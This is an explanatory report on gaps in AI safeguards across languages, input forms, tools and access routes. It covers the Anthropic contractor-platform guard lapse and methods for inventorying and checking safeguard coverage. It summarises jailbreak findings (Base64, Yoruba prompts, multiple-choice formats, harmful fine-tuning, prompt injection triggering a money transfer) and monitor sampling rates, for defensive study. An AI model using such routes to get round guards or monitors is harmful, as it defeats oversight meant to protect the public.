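# Gaps in AI safeguards across input types, tools and access routes

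## What safeguards are and how gaps in them arise

AI safeguards are measures that developers use to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer system. The best known is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline. Developers may also run separate filters around the model, review logged traffic afterwards, and limit who has access. They first designed most of these safeguards for a person typing English into a chat window. But the same model can often read images, process speech, answer in dozens of languages, run software on a user's behalf, and work through thousands of requests in a batch with nobody watching. A safeguard that works in the chat window may be weaker in those settings or may not run at all.

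### One request, from user to model and back

Suppose someone types a request for dangerous chemistry into a chat app. Access controls act before any software reads the text. The account's permissions determine which model version will answer and which other safeguards will run. A classifier guard, which is a separate model, then reads inputs or outputs in real time and blocks those it judges harmful. Guards do both prompt moderation, which means judging the user's request, and response moderation, which means judging the model's answer in light of that request (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Reconstructed*).

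A request that passes the input guard reaches the model, where refusal training acts. The tendency to decline is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry, so it has no separate off switch and is present wherever the model is used. However, it may not take effect on every request.

If the model answers, an output guard checks the answer. Chat apps display text as the model produces it, so a guard that waits for the complete answer acts after the user has already read it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead holds text in a buffer and releases each sentence only once the guard has passed it, while the model writes the next. Across five benchmarks, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged about 7% of safe ones.

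Offline monitoring comes last: software or people go through logged traffic to find misuse that nothing blocked. It can afford to be slow. The page where Anthropic (2023) publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling severe risks, carries a non-binding plan from October 2024 in which a small, cheap model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The plan combines this monitoring with access controls, real-time classifiers on inputs and outputs, and a procedure for patching newly found jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. (A 2025 report covers the safeguards that Anthropic went on to deploy.)

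The layers in that plan depend on one another. The real-time classifiers are trained on what monitoring finds, so they can't learn from traffic that escapes monitoring. Anthropic also planned to relax safeguards for partners it had vetted, relying on the vetting to compensate. Such an exemption, a setting that switches off a safeguard for a chosen user, team or platform, is reasonable for safety testing. But if the setting reaches people the company never vetted, neither the safeguard nor the vetting applies to them. The plan lists "maintaining cross-platform consistency" among the problems still to solve.

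### Paths and coverage gaps

A path is the combination of model version, access route, input form, language, settings and user permissions by which a request reaches a model and an output comes back. The access route is the product or connection that carries the request, such as a chat app or an API (the interface that other software uses to call the model). Changing any part of this combination makes a new path, so a question typed in English into the chat app and the same question spoken in Yoruba through the API take different paths, even if the same model answers both. A coverage gap is a path on which a safeguard that protects the main path is missing or clearly weaker.

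A safeguard is missing when it does not run on a given path. For example, a developer might launch a batch service, which takes a file of requests and returns the answers hours later, and connect it straight to the model without the call to the classifier guard that the chat app makes. However good the guard is, it then checks none of the batch requests. Anthropic had a lapse of this kind on a contractor platform.

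Weak transfer means that a safeguard runs on a path but does not detect harm in the form it takes there. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven frontier models five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. They kept the model, task and objects the same and changed only the interface. When a user asked in text for step-by-step instructions, the models refused 73% of requests. When the models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on the method of control. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same refusal training throughout, but it refused every text request and none of its trials on a physical robot.

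Missing safeguards and weak transfer need different tests because they have different causes. A missing safeguard is a matter of software configuration. An engineer can check whether a path calls the guard by reading the settings or tracing one request through the logs, and the result holds for every request until somebody changes the configuration. Weak transfer depends on how a model generalises, which cannot be read from the settings. Testing for it requires sending many harmful requests in both forms and comparing the two rates, and small samples make that comparison uncertain. A harmful answer alone does not show which gap a tester has found, since a guard that never ran and a guard that misjudged the text produce the same output. Fixing a missing safeguard usually requires a change in routing, while fixing weak transfer requires new training data or a different guard.

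Both gaps let a user avoid a safeguard, whereas a jailbreak on the main path has to be worded to get past every layer. That takes skill and repeated attempts, which leave records for offline monitoring. On a path with a coverage gap, a plainly worded request may be enough. A developer can therefore put a lot of work into making the chat app resist jailbreaks without making a path that bypasses the app's safeguards any safer. The distinction is less clear when a user disguises a request, for example by typing it in code into the ordinary chat window, because the access route is the usual one but the safeguards may not recognise the form of the input.

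### Why safety training carries over weakly

The standard explanation of weak transfer came from that borderline case. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces weak transfer to how models are trained. A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining on a large and varied body of text. Safety training comes later and uses a much narrower set of examples. The model can therefore handle inputs that safety training never covered, and on those inputs it knows how to help but hasn't learned to refuse. The paper calls this mismatched generalization.

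Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as plain letters and digits. They tested 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing. In plain English, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with none. When an attack used Base64 for both request and answer, the figures rose to 34% and 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3%, with 91% of its replies unclear, because it mostly could not read the encoding. The stronger models were vulnerable because they could read it. A filter that cannot decode Base64 would also miss harmful requests written in it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they called safety-capability parity.

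All these models are long out of date. The explanation was partly conjecture, since Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data and described their confirmation as indirect. They also proposed a second mechanism, competing objectives, in which a prompt brings a model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two mechanisms a "prominent hypothesis" and said the specific reasons for such failures were poorly understood.

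Some later experiments support and extend this idea. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), researchers trained student models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in quadcopter navigation and in a language-model agent that worked with customer records. The students learned the training tasks about equally well from both teachers, but imitating the safe teacher was considerably harder on new tasks. If large commercial models behave the same way, the problem is partly a shortage of safety data and partly that safe behaviour is harder to extend to new tasks.

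In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity calculated by subtracting the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Erasing it makes a model comply. They tested small open models in 14 languages and found that a direction extracted from English alone could be used to switch off refusal in the others as well. The mechanism for refusal therefore carries over from English, but it often isn't triggered in other languages because the models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly, which leaves the signal to refuse weak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English, 2.4% in Spanish, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. A follow-up, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), found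 that the English direction also worked on Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, but that prompts in Bashkir and Tajik yielded no direction strong enough to control refusal in any language.

A change of format within English can have a similar effect. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two open models of about eight billion parameters the same hazardous science and security questions with and without answer options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they usually declined in open form, and they answered those questions about as accurately as the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the internal activity on refused open questions had a similarity of about 0.11 to the refusal direction. For the multiple-choice versions it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless text. Disabling the components that push the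 model towards an answer letter raised the probability of a word that opens a refusal from under 1% to about 5%. This restored refusal only partly, and the effect was weaker in the second model. The trigger was the instruction to reply in a set format. That fits competing objectives at least as well as mismatched generalization, and the two may be hard to distinguish in practice.

The robot experiment by Sun and colleagues only partly fits mismatched generalization, which assumes that ability carries over and safety does not. In some cases, part of the ability was missing too. Two models took a baby doll for "a white bag-like object". The models never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in the 174 runs where they complied with the burner task, although they cite those dangers in text. But poor perception doesn't fully explain the result. When given a list naming the objects, the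 models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 text samples and in none of the trials where they moved the simulated arm. Sun and colleagues used one wording per task and few trials per condition, so the size of the drop in refusals is less certain than its direction.

There is also evidence that safety training can reach well beyond its examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. In OpenAI's published sample, the model o1 receives a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher, decodes it, recognises the purpose and refuses. Wei and colleagues saw the ability to decode such requests as an opening for attack, but here it helps the model refuse. In 2026 OpenAI mixed a small share of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for well-being into an otherwise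 ordinary training run. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), safety training in respecting limits on a model's authority still reduced profitable violations on 24 new tasks, including ones that worded the permission differently or set a separate limit for each account.

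None of these results rules out a sharp loss of protection on a particular route. The new tasks in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* were fairly similar to the training tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from giving a model extra documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI partway through training. Both sets of documents improved behaviour on chat tests by a similar amount, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to what they said about AI. Neither set made any difference on tests where the model acted as an agent. Together with the robot results, this suggests that safeguards hold up better when the wording changes than when the model goes from talking to acting, though no single study has compared the two directly.

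### The same imbalance in classifier guards

A classifier guard is usually also a language model trained on labelled examples, so the argument about narrow safety data applies to it too. Testing of recent guards can also be narrow. LLaDA-Guard, built by Lek and colleagues, had the best average score of 13 guards at a fixed threshold, but its main evaluation covers English benchmarks, and they did not test it on other languages, images or audio. Yu and colleagues developed and tested SentGuard, which uses a buffer to release one checked sentence at a time, on text alone. They note that harmful content in audio may unfold without clear sentence boundaries, so the buffer would need to be redesigned for speech.

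Lek and colleagues also found a possible reason why guards might work less well in other languages and input types. They attached the same safe answer first to a safe request and then to an unsafe one, and asked each guard to judge only the answer. Switching to the unsafe request raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, a widely used guard from Alibaba, and by 6 points for LLaDA-Guard. Many guards evidently react to familiar cues near the text they should be judging. Such guards have less information to use when those cues look different or are missing, as in another language or in a picture.

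*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a guard that covers both images and many languages, and notes that PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, two multilingual guards, remain primarily text-only. Guards with wide coverage can still miss unsafe content. In a comparison in *SingGuard* (2026), 95% of the prompts that Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged in one multilingual benchmark were unsafe, but it flagged only 29% of the unsafe prompts. *TWGuard* (2026) adds that support for a language does not ensure reliable performance in its regional varieties.

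Safeguards can also block too much. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that, outside English, open models of 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much when used as guards, while every guard that blocked too little had fewer than 10 billion. Neither fault showed up in an English-only evaluation. Guards built specifically for AI agents were the most sensitive to language. Some of them blocked too much and others too little, so a developer has to measure each guard separately.

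## Listing every path to a model

A developer needs a list of every path to its models before it can test its safeguards for coverage gaps. Each product team usually knows its own paths, but someone has to combine them into one list, and a whole access route can be left out. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report omitted the platforms its contractors used, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

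### The dimensions of a path

An inventory starts with seven headings: model version, access route, input and output form, language, tools, request settings, and user permissions. Under each heading, the developer lists every value in use anywhere in the company, as well as available values that hardly anyone uses.

The newest model is usually one of many that customers can use. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's public list of models awaiting retirement had 34 entries, all still available, including a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 that customers can call until 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples, keep running until their base model shuts down. Some customers may also be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by reserving dedicated capacity, so a date in the documentation doesn't prove that nobody can use the model. The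 list also needs fallback models, which take over when the main model is overloaded or unavailable, often without the user noticing.

Access routes include the chat app, the API, batch jobs and cloud resellers, which sell access to a developer's models through their own platforms. Internal routes, which are easier to overlook, include staff tools, the platforms where contractors write and rate conversations, and accounts for outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company was still building at the time to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

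Input and output types need listing in pairs, because a model that reads images and replies in text poses a different problem from one that generates images. Noting any conversion before the input reaches the model also helps. One voice app may turn speech into text and send the model the transcript, while another sends the audio directly. The two apps look the same to a user, but a text guard can check only the transcript.

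A useful list of languages includes every language the model can answer in, which is normally more than the app's menu offers. Languages without official support belong on the list because refusal can be far weaker in them, as it was for Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba.

Tools are functions a model can use, such as searching the web or running code. The developer provides some, and customers define others. Since the developer can't list customer-defined tools one by one, the inventory describes them as a type. Request settings include the output format, the amount of reasoning, and whether a job runs in the background. Even settings that look minor are worth recording, because in the multiple-choice experiment described earlier, an instruction to answer with a letter was enough to suppress refusal.

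The last heading covers what each user may do and which exemptions apply. In August 2026, OpenAI announced two access tiers for approved cyber defenders in its *Changelog*, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. A user's permissions can also determine which model version they get. When OpenAI announced the retirement of an older cyber model, it recommended switching to "the most capable cyber model available to you", which varies by customer.

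Five model versions, six access routes, three input forms, 40 languages and four sets of tools make 14,400 paths, before counting settings or permissions. A table with a row for each path would be too large to keep up to date. A workable rule is to start a new row only where the owner, the expected safeguards or the software that calls those safeguards changes, and to record the other values inside the row. The combinations to test can then be chosen when designing the tests.

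### Filling the list from documents and from traffic

A developer can fill in the headings from documents, which describe what should exist, or from traffic, which records what people and software send. Each source misses things the other can show.

The documents include product pages, API references, changelogs, reseller contracts, contractor agreements and the register of exemptions. Part of this work can be automated. OpenAI, for example, offers an API call that lists its models and any shutdown dates. Documents are the better source for a new feature that has no users yet. But someone has to write them and keep them current, and an engineer who sets up a temporary connection during an outage may not do either.

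The search through traffic starts at the gateway, the server that receives requests and passes them to the model. An engineer extracts every distinct combination of calling service, model version, input type, tools and safeguard settings over a period long enough to catch monthly jobs, say 90 days. The engineer also uses the register of API keys, the secret codes that identify callers, to trace each active key to a person or service. If a key has no owner or its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose, the engineer lists it as a separate path.

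API keys need review because people can copy them and use them elsewhere. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work, The Next Web reported. The access stayed open for several weeks. A review of keys and their traffic might have found this path, which no product document would have listed.

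Traffic records can also miss paths. They do not show a path that nobody used during the period, and requests through a reseller may appear only in the reseller's logs. A research tool may connect directly to the model servers, bypassing the gateway, and an exemption may turn off logging along with the guard. To look for unlogged requests, the engineer can compare the number of requests in the gateway log with the number the model servers processed. If the servers processed more, some requests probably arrived another way.

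Comparing the two lists produces the first findings, before anyone sends a harmful test request. If a path appears only in traffic, someone may have built it without review, it may still be running after its documentation was removed, or an intruder may be using it. If a path appears only in documents, it may be closed or unused, or its requests may be bypassing the log. Sending one harmless, labelled request and looking for it in the logs will usually show which is true. The lists can also differ on a path that appears in both, such as when the documents describe a text-only service but the logs contain images.

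### How new functions added paths to GPT-4

New functions can open paths around an existing model's safeguards. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) tested fine-tuning, function calling and knowledge retrieval, which OpenAI had recently added to its API, and found that all three weakened or bypassed protections.

OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data rejected both of the openly harmful datasets submitted for GPT-4. It accepted harmless datasets, but training on some of them still removed the model's safeguards. Before fine-tuning, 0.8% of GPT-4's answers to 520 harmful requests received the highest harmfulness rating. Training on 100 question-and-answer pairs labelled safe raised that share to 71.2%, and the most damaging combination of harmless datasets raised it to 80.8%. Training on 1,000 ordinary instructions alone barely changed it.

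These figures come from prompts that also supplied the opening words of an answer. Without those words, the model that had reached 80.8% gave harmful answers to only 3.5% of requests, so a quick check using the requests alone could have missed the problem. The original GPT-4 consistently refused even when the prompt included the opening words.

Small amounts of harmful data could also get past the filter when the researchers mixed them with ordinary examples. Training on 15 hostile examples about a politician, among 2,269 harmless ones, raised the number of negative answers about her from one in 20 to six in 20. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4 on ten real e-mail addresses and then asked it for the addresses of 20 other people. It got ten right, two of which were hard to guess.

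Function calling lets a model trigger software that a customer provides. The researchers built an assistant for an imaginary food delivery service, with functions for showing the menu, placing orders and checking refunds. The assistant gave users the full technical description of its functions, called any of them with whatever values a user supplied, and helped attack one of them. Models sometimes refused calls that looked harmful, but the researchers easily persuaded them to comply.

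Knowledge retrieval lets an assistant search uploaded documents. When a document contained planted instructions, the assistant followed them instead of summarising the text. This is prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its user. In one case the researchers had also supplied a function for transferring money, and the planted instructions made the assistant call it. An inventory that lists documents and functions separately, with no row for an assistant that has both, would miss this path. The attack failed when the user asked about a section without the planted instruction, because the assistant did not retrieve the part that contained it.

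The fine-tuning results are quantitative, though GPT-4 did the grading. The results for function calling and retrieval are worked examples, which prove that the failures were possible but give little indication of how often they would occur. The researchers also tried and failed to jailbreak GPT-4 by placing requests in function outputs and retrieved documents, in case it treated these as more authoritative than a user's message. They recommended repeating the test on later models, since training a model to use such functions could introduce the weakness. More broadly, they advised testing every new API carefully, even if the underlying model has not changed.

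OpenAI has since closed, or is closing, the services that the researchers tested. It stopped accepting new organisations for self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs. Their existing fine-tuned models will still be available after that date, until OpenAI retires the base models.

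OpenAI's Assistants API, which hosted function calling and retrieval, closed on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* directs developers to the Responses API, which adds web search, computer use and MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Microsoft set the same retirement date for the version it sold through its Azure cloud. Collab365's *Azure OpenAI retires Assistants API next week* (2026) noted that Microsoft steered customers to its own Foundry Agents service. Anyone keeping an inventory therefore had to replace one closed service with at least two successors, run by different companies. OpenAI's guide also told developers to rebuild each assistant as a reusable "prompt object", a feature that OpenAI then scheduled to close on 30 November.

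### What official guidance and threat modelling add

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires organisations that adopt it to keep "a comprehensive inventory of their assets", including how the assets connect and depend on one another. ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European standard, contains the same provision.

An asset inventory helps developers list the paths to a model, but it is not itself a list of them. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives datasets, models, software dependencies, hardware and system configurations as examples of what to record. An inventory can correctly record two services and the model and guard they share, even if only one of the services calls the guard. A developer could therefore satisfy the inventory provision without knowing which requests skip a safeguard.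 The government-commissioned guide also treats misuse of AI models as outside its scope, although it lists controls that help against misuse.

Other parts of the code fill some of the gap. They require operators to log system and user actions, which provides data for an inventory of paths based on traffic. They also recommend an audit log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration. If the developer records the date of each change and the paths it affects, it can tell which test results are out of date.

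The code also requires threat modelling, a standard computer security method for finding and addressing what could go wrong in a system. For each path, someone asks who might misuse it, what they could obtain, and which safeguard would stop them. Sotiropoulos suggests listing all of an AI system's connections and permissions, then asking a security specialist what harm they could cause with the same access. He also advises checking what happens if someone uses the connections in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose. For the GPT-4 assistant, the list would have included both the uploaded document and the money-transfer function.

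Threat modelling also covers functions that a product doesn't use. If a company builds a text-only support chatbot on a model that can read images, Sotiropoulos recommends considering what an attacker could do by sending images, and blocking unused forms of input. For companies that sell model access, he proposes a separate API for customers who need only text. This limits what those customers can reach, but adds an access route that the developer must list and test.

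### A sample inventory

The table shows part of an inventory for an imaginary developer, Halden, whose current model is H3 and whose previous one is H2. The owner column lists the team that must keep each path's safeguards running and arrange the tests. The safeguards column lists the safeguards Halden expects to run on each path, but someone still has to confirm that they do.

| Path | Appears in | Owner | Safeguards expected | Last tested |
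|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3, chat app, typed text | Both lists | Chat team | Refusal training, input and output guards, offline monitoring | 12 Nov 2026, English only |
| H3, chat app, speech in and out | Both lists | Voice team | Refusal training, guards on the transcript, offline monitoring | 3 Sep 2026 |
| H3, API, text and images, customers' own tools | Both lists | API team | Refusal training, input and output guards, offline monitoring | 20 Oct 2026, text only |
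| H3, batch jobs, text | Both lists | API team | Refusal training, output guard, offline monitoring | Never |
| H2, API, fallback when H3 is overloaded | Traffic only | None | Not recorded | Never |
| H2, customers' fine-tuned versions, API | Both lists | Fine-tuning team | Training-data filter, output guard, offline monitoring | 15 Jul 2026 |
| H3, cloud reseller, text and images | Documents only | Partnerships team | Refusal training, reseller's guards and monitoring | 8 Jun 2026, by the reseller |
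| H3, contractor platform, guards off | Documents only | Data team | Refusal training, vetting, offline monitoring | Never |
| H3, staff coding agent, can run code | Traffic only | None | Not recorded | Never |
| H3, outside testers, guards off until 31 Jan 2027 | Both lists | Safety team | Vetting, named accounts, offline monitoring | 1 Dec 2026 |

The contractor platform needs attention first. Halden's contractors rated thousands of conversations last month, but none of those conversations appear in the gateway log. The contractors' requests must be reaching H3 without leaving a record, so the offline monitoring in the fourth column probably has no data to check. The reseller's row also appears only in documents, but Halden expected that because the reseller keeps the logs. The partnerships team can ask the reseller for a summary of those logs.

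The fallback to H2 and the staff coding agent have no owner, so nobody can say which safeguards should run on them. Halden has to assign each to a team or close it. The API row has a recent test date, in October, but that test covered only text. Halden should give images their own row, marked "never", or readers will assume the test covered both. The chat app row has the same problem with languages other than English.

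For an exemption, the end date matters as much as the test date. The outside testers' access expires on 31 January, so someone can check on 1 February that the guards are back on. The contractor platform's exemption has no end date, so its guards will stay off until someone decides to turn them back on.

### When to make a new list

There is no way to prove that an inventory is complete. Even if the two lists match, a path that was neither documented nor logged would be missing from both. After Anthropic discovered the lapse on its contractor platforms, it concluded that it was more likely to have other, similar problems it didn't know about.

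A developer can still decide in advance what will prompt a new search. Any new entry under one of the seven headings should prompt one, such as a new model version, reseller, input form, tool or exemption. The UK government's code similarly requires threat modelling whenever an organisation adds or changes a setting, and recommends treating a major update as a new model with new security tests. Changes to the gateway or to the software that calls the guards should also prompt a search, because they can alter many paths at once without adding any.

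Other triggers for a search include an unfamiliar key or service in the logs, a harmful output that no listed path can explain, and a gap found at another company. Anthropic said that it publishes its own failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones. A regular search also catches changes that nobody reported. Sotiropoulos interprets "regularly" as anything from continuous to weekly for high-risk systems, and quarterly or yearly for lower-risk ones. An automatic comparison of traffic with the current list could run every day, and the slower search through contracts and exemptions could happen each quarter.

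## Checking that safeguards run on every path

An expected safeguard can be missing for a long time before anyone notices. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) disclosed that the company's safeguards against biological weapons had not run for eleven months on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web, no other developer had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the case offers an unusual chance to work out which checks would catch a missing one.

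### Eleven months without a guard

In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifier guards that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those guards did not run on any traffic from its feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access during that period and generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day.

The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic wrote that many vendors' screening could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1, the company's first chemical and biological threat model, covers individuals and small groups with limited resources. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a would-be attacker could probably have got hired by a vendor for a job such as red-teaming, which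 involves trying to provoke harmful answers.

The cause was a single flag, a setting that controls how the software handles a request, which Anthropic had meant for internal use only. The flag switched off both blocking and the record of what the guard would have flagged, so no such traffic reached reviewers. The guard's log would have shown no flags from the feedback platforms, just as it would if nobody had misused them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, pointed out that the conversations themselves were still saved. Without them, Anthropic could not have searched for misuse later.

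When Anthropic described these safeguards in 2025, its analysis of their effectiveness covered human red-teaming, automated evaluations, a bug bounty and the speed of its response to new jailbreaks. These tests were of little help here because they measure how well a guard works on the text it receives, and so don't reveal that a platform with 50,000 users is sending it no text.

### The search for misuse

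After discovering the lapse, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve harmless or harmful ends.

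Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. As ai.rud.is summarises the reasoning, meaningful help with a biological weapon requires repeated interaction over weeks. The blogger thezvi disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because someone stuck on one step might need only one answer. If thezvi is right, the shortness of the conversations offers little reassurance, and the case for low harm depends mainly on what staff found when they read the transcripts.

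The evidence is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic itself had identified a red-teaming job as a way to gain access, and a malicious contractor's questions would have looked much like everyone else's. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If 19 of the 378 (5%) had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all about one time in five. The search also covered only what people typed, so it could have missed a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. Outside scrutiny has not settled whether there was misuse either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different section and relies only on Anthropic's own text.

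In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", but in August Anthropic raised that rating to "low". The February rating had relied partly on manual vetting of users who had exemptions from the classifier guards. The contractors had such an exemption in practice, but Anthropic had not vetted them and had left their platforms out of its assessment.

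### A stolen key to the same platforms

In the incident described earlier, the contractors who obtained an API key worked for data-labelling vendors and had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. For roughly two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without guards to block biological misuse.

Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data, and the access ran through the vendor's environment, not the production API. thezvi thought weapons work was unlikely and worried more about distillation, training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities.

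The ninety-minute response was fast, but the access had already been open for several weeks, and the report came from someone outside the company. The incident also shows a problem with giving exemptions to a platform instead of a person, because anyone who obtains a key to the platform may also get the exemption.

### Sending a harmless test input

Antivirus companies have long agreed to treat a short, harmless file, the EICAR test file, as a virus, so that anyone can confirm that a scanner is working without handling a real virus. A developer can run a similar live check on a classifier guard by choosing a meaningless string of characters, training the guard to flag it, and scheduling a job that sends the string along every path once an hour. The guard should log the string on every path and block it on all except exempt paths, where the request should go through. If a log entry is missing,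 the job alerts the path's owner.

The test job has to sign in the way an ordinary user of that path would. Anthropic's flag affected traffic from the feedback platforms, so a test from a contractor's account would have failed in its first hour, while the same test from an engineer's normal API account would have passed every time.

If engineers write the rule for recognising the test string into the software that calls the guard, the test can succeed while the guard itself is down or running an old version. A second test avoids this by using a harmless passage that the guard wrongly but reliably scores as dangerous. Engineers need to choose a new passage whenever retraining corrects the mistake. Testing an output guard requires a separate string that the input guard ignores, sent in a request that asks the model to repeat it.

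A test input cannot detect weak transfer, and it checks only the paths the developer has listed. For example, Anthropic might well not have sent one to platforms it had left out of its February risk assessment.

### Counting requests against verdicts

Traffic reconciliation compares the requests a model served with the requests a guard screened. It depends less on the list because it starts at the model servers, which have to process every request no matter how it arrived. The server gives each request an identifier, and the guard records the same identifier with its verdict. A regular job then looks for identifiers with no verdict and groups them by the service or API key that sent the requests. An unknown platform would appear in the results as a caller whose requests the guard had not screened.

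The grouping matters because a company-wide total can hide a complete failure on one path. Suppose a developer serves 200 million requests a day, and 400,000 of them come from a feedback platform with no guard. Only 0.2% of all requests would lack a verdict, and an engineer could easily attribute that to time-outs and lost log entries. A separate count for the platform would show that none of its requests had a verdict.

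The job also has to count distinct requests rather than verdicts, because a guard that checks a long answer in pieces may record ten verdicts for one request. The nine extra verdicts could cancel out nine unscreened requests elsewhere.

Some monitors read only a sample of traffic, so a developer has to record the share it expects them to read on each path. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitoring of its own staff covered a quarter of potentially impactful tool calls from common coding agents, but 0.2% of other internal API traffic that showed signs of tool use. If the system sampled each request independently at that lower rate, an agent that made 50 such requests would have about a 10% chance of having at least one read. The developer may have intended a 0.2% rate for that traffic, but the same rate on a customer chat app would indicate a serious fault.

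### Keeping the log when blocking is off

Developers can have good reasons to switch off blocking for some users. Red-teamers may need to see what a model would produce without its guard, and biologists may have legitimate questions that the guard wrongly blocks. The developer can still record the guard's verdicts in both cases, so blocking and logging should have separate switches.

The software can have the guard read each request and log a verdict before checking whether an exemption applies. The verdict is then recorded even if an exemption changes what happens to the request. If Anthropic's flag had worked this way, reviewers could have examined suspicious conversations from May 2025 onwards. If the live guard had flagged the same 1,197 transcripts as the later review, reviewers would have had fewer than four a day to read on average.

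Running a guard on exempt traffic uses computing power, and keeping records may conflict with promises to customers. Some customers pay for the developer to keep none of their conversations. For them, the developer could keep only the verdict, time and identifier, which is enough for reconciliation but not for investigating a flag. ai.rud.is reported that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because some harmful projects become visible only across many requests.

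An exemption also needs a named owner, a list of the people it covers and an end date. With a 90-day limit, a flag set in May 2025 would have come up for renewal three times before April 2026. Someone would then have had to explain why a setting for internal use covered about 50,000 people at outside vendors. Renewals can become a formality, so an automatic alert is also useful, for example one sent the first time an account outside the company uses an internal exemption.

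Under the strictest arrangement, the model server withholds every answer that lacks a verdict from the guard. If engineers forgot to connect the guard to a new batch service, the service would fail on its first request, and they would have to fix it before launch. But the product would also go down whenever the guard did, so a developer might limit the rule to its most capable models. The rule might not have prevented Anthropic's lapse, because if the server accepts an exemption flag in place of a verdict, traffic that was flagged by mistake still passes the check. To prevent this, the server has to require a verdict even for exempt users' traffic and use the exemption only to determine whether to act on that verdict.

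### How long a silence is suspicious

A long enough period without flags on a busy path is a reason to check whether the guard is broken, because a working guard would flag something from time to time. How long depends on the usual rate of flags. If flags arrive independently at an average of λ a day, the chance of seeing none for t days is e<sup>−λt</sup>.

The 1,197 flagged transcripts in the review of the feedback platforms average 3.6 a day over about 335 days. At that rate, a working guard would be expected to flag 10.7 transcripts in three days, and the chance of it flagging none is about 2 in 100,000. But the company's own teams and red-teamers accounted for most of those transcripts. The other 62 average only one every five or six days, and at that rate a working guard has a 2% chance of going three weeks without flagging anything.

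The alarm runs all year, and each gap between flags has a 2% chance of setting it off by mistake, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is higher than 2%. The last column of the table accounts for this.

| Transcripts counted | Average flags a day | Length of silence | Chance of that silence with a working guard | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,197 | 3.6 | 3 days | 0.002% | One in 35 years |
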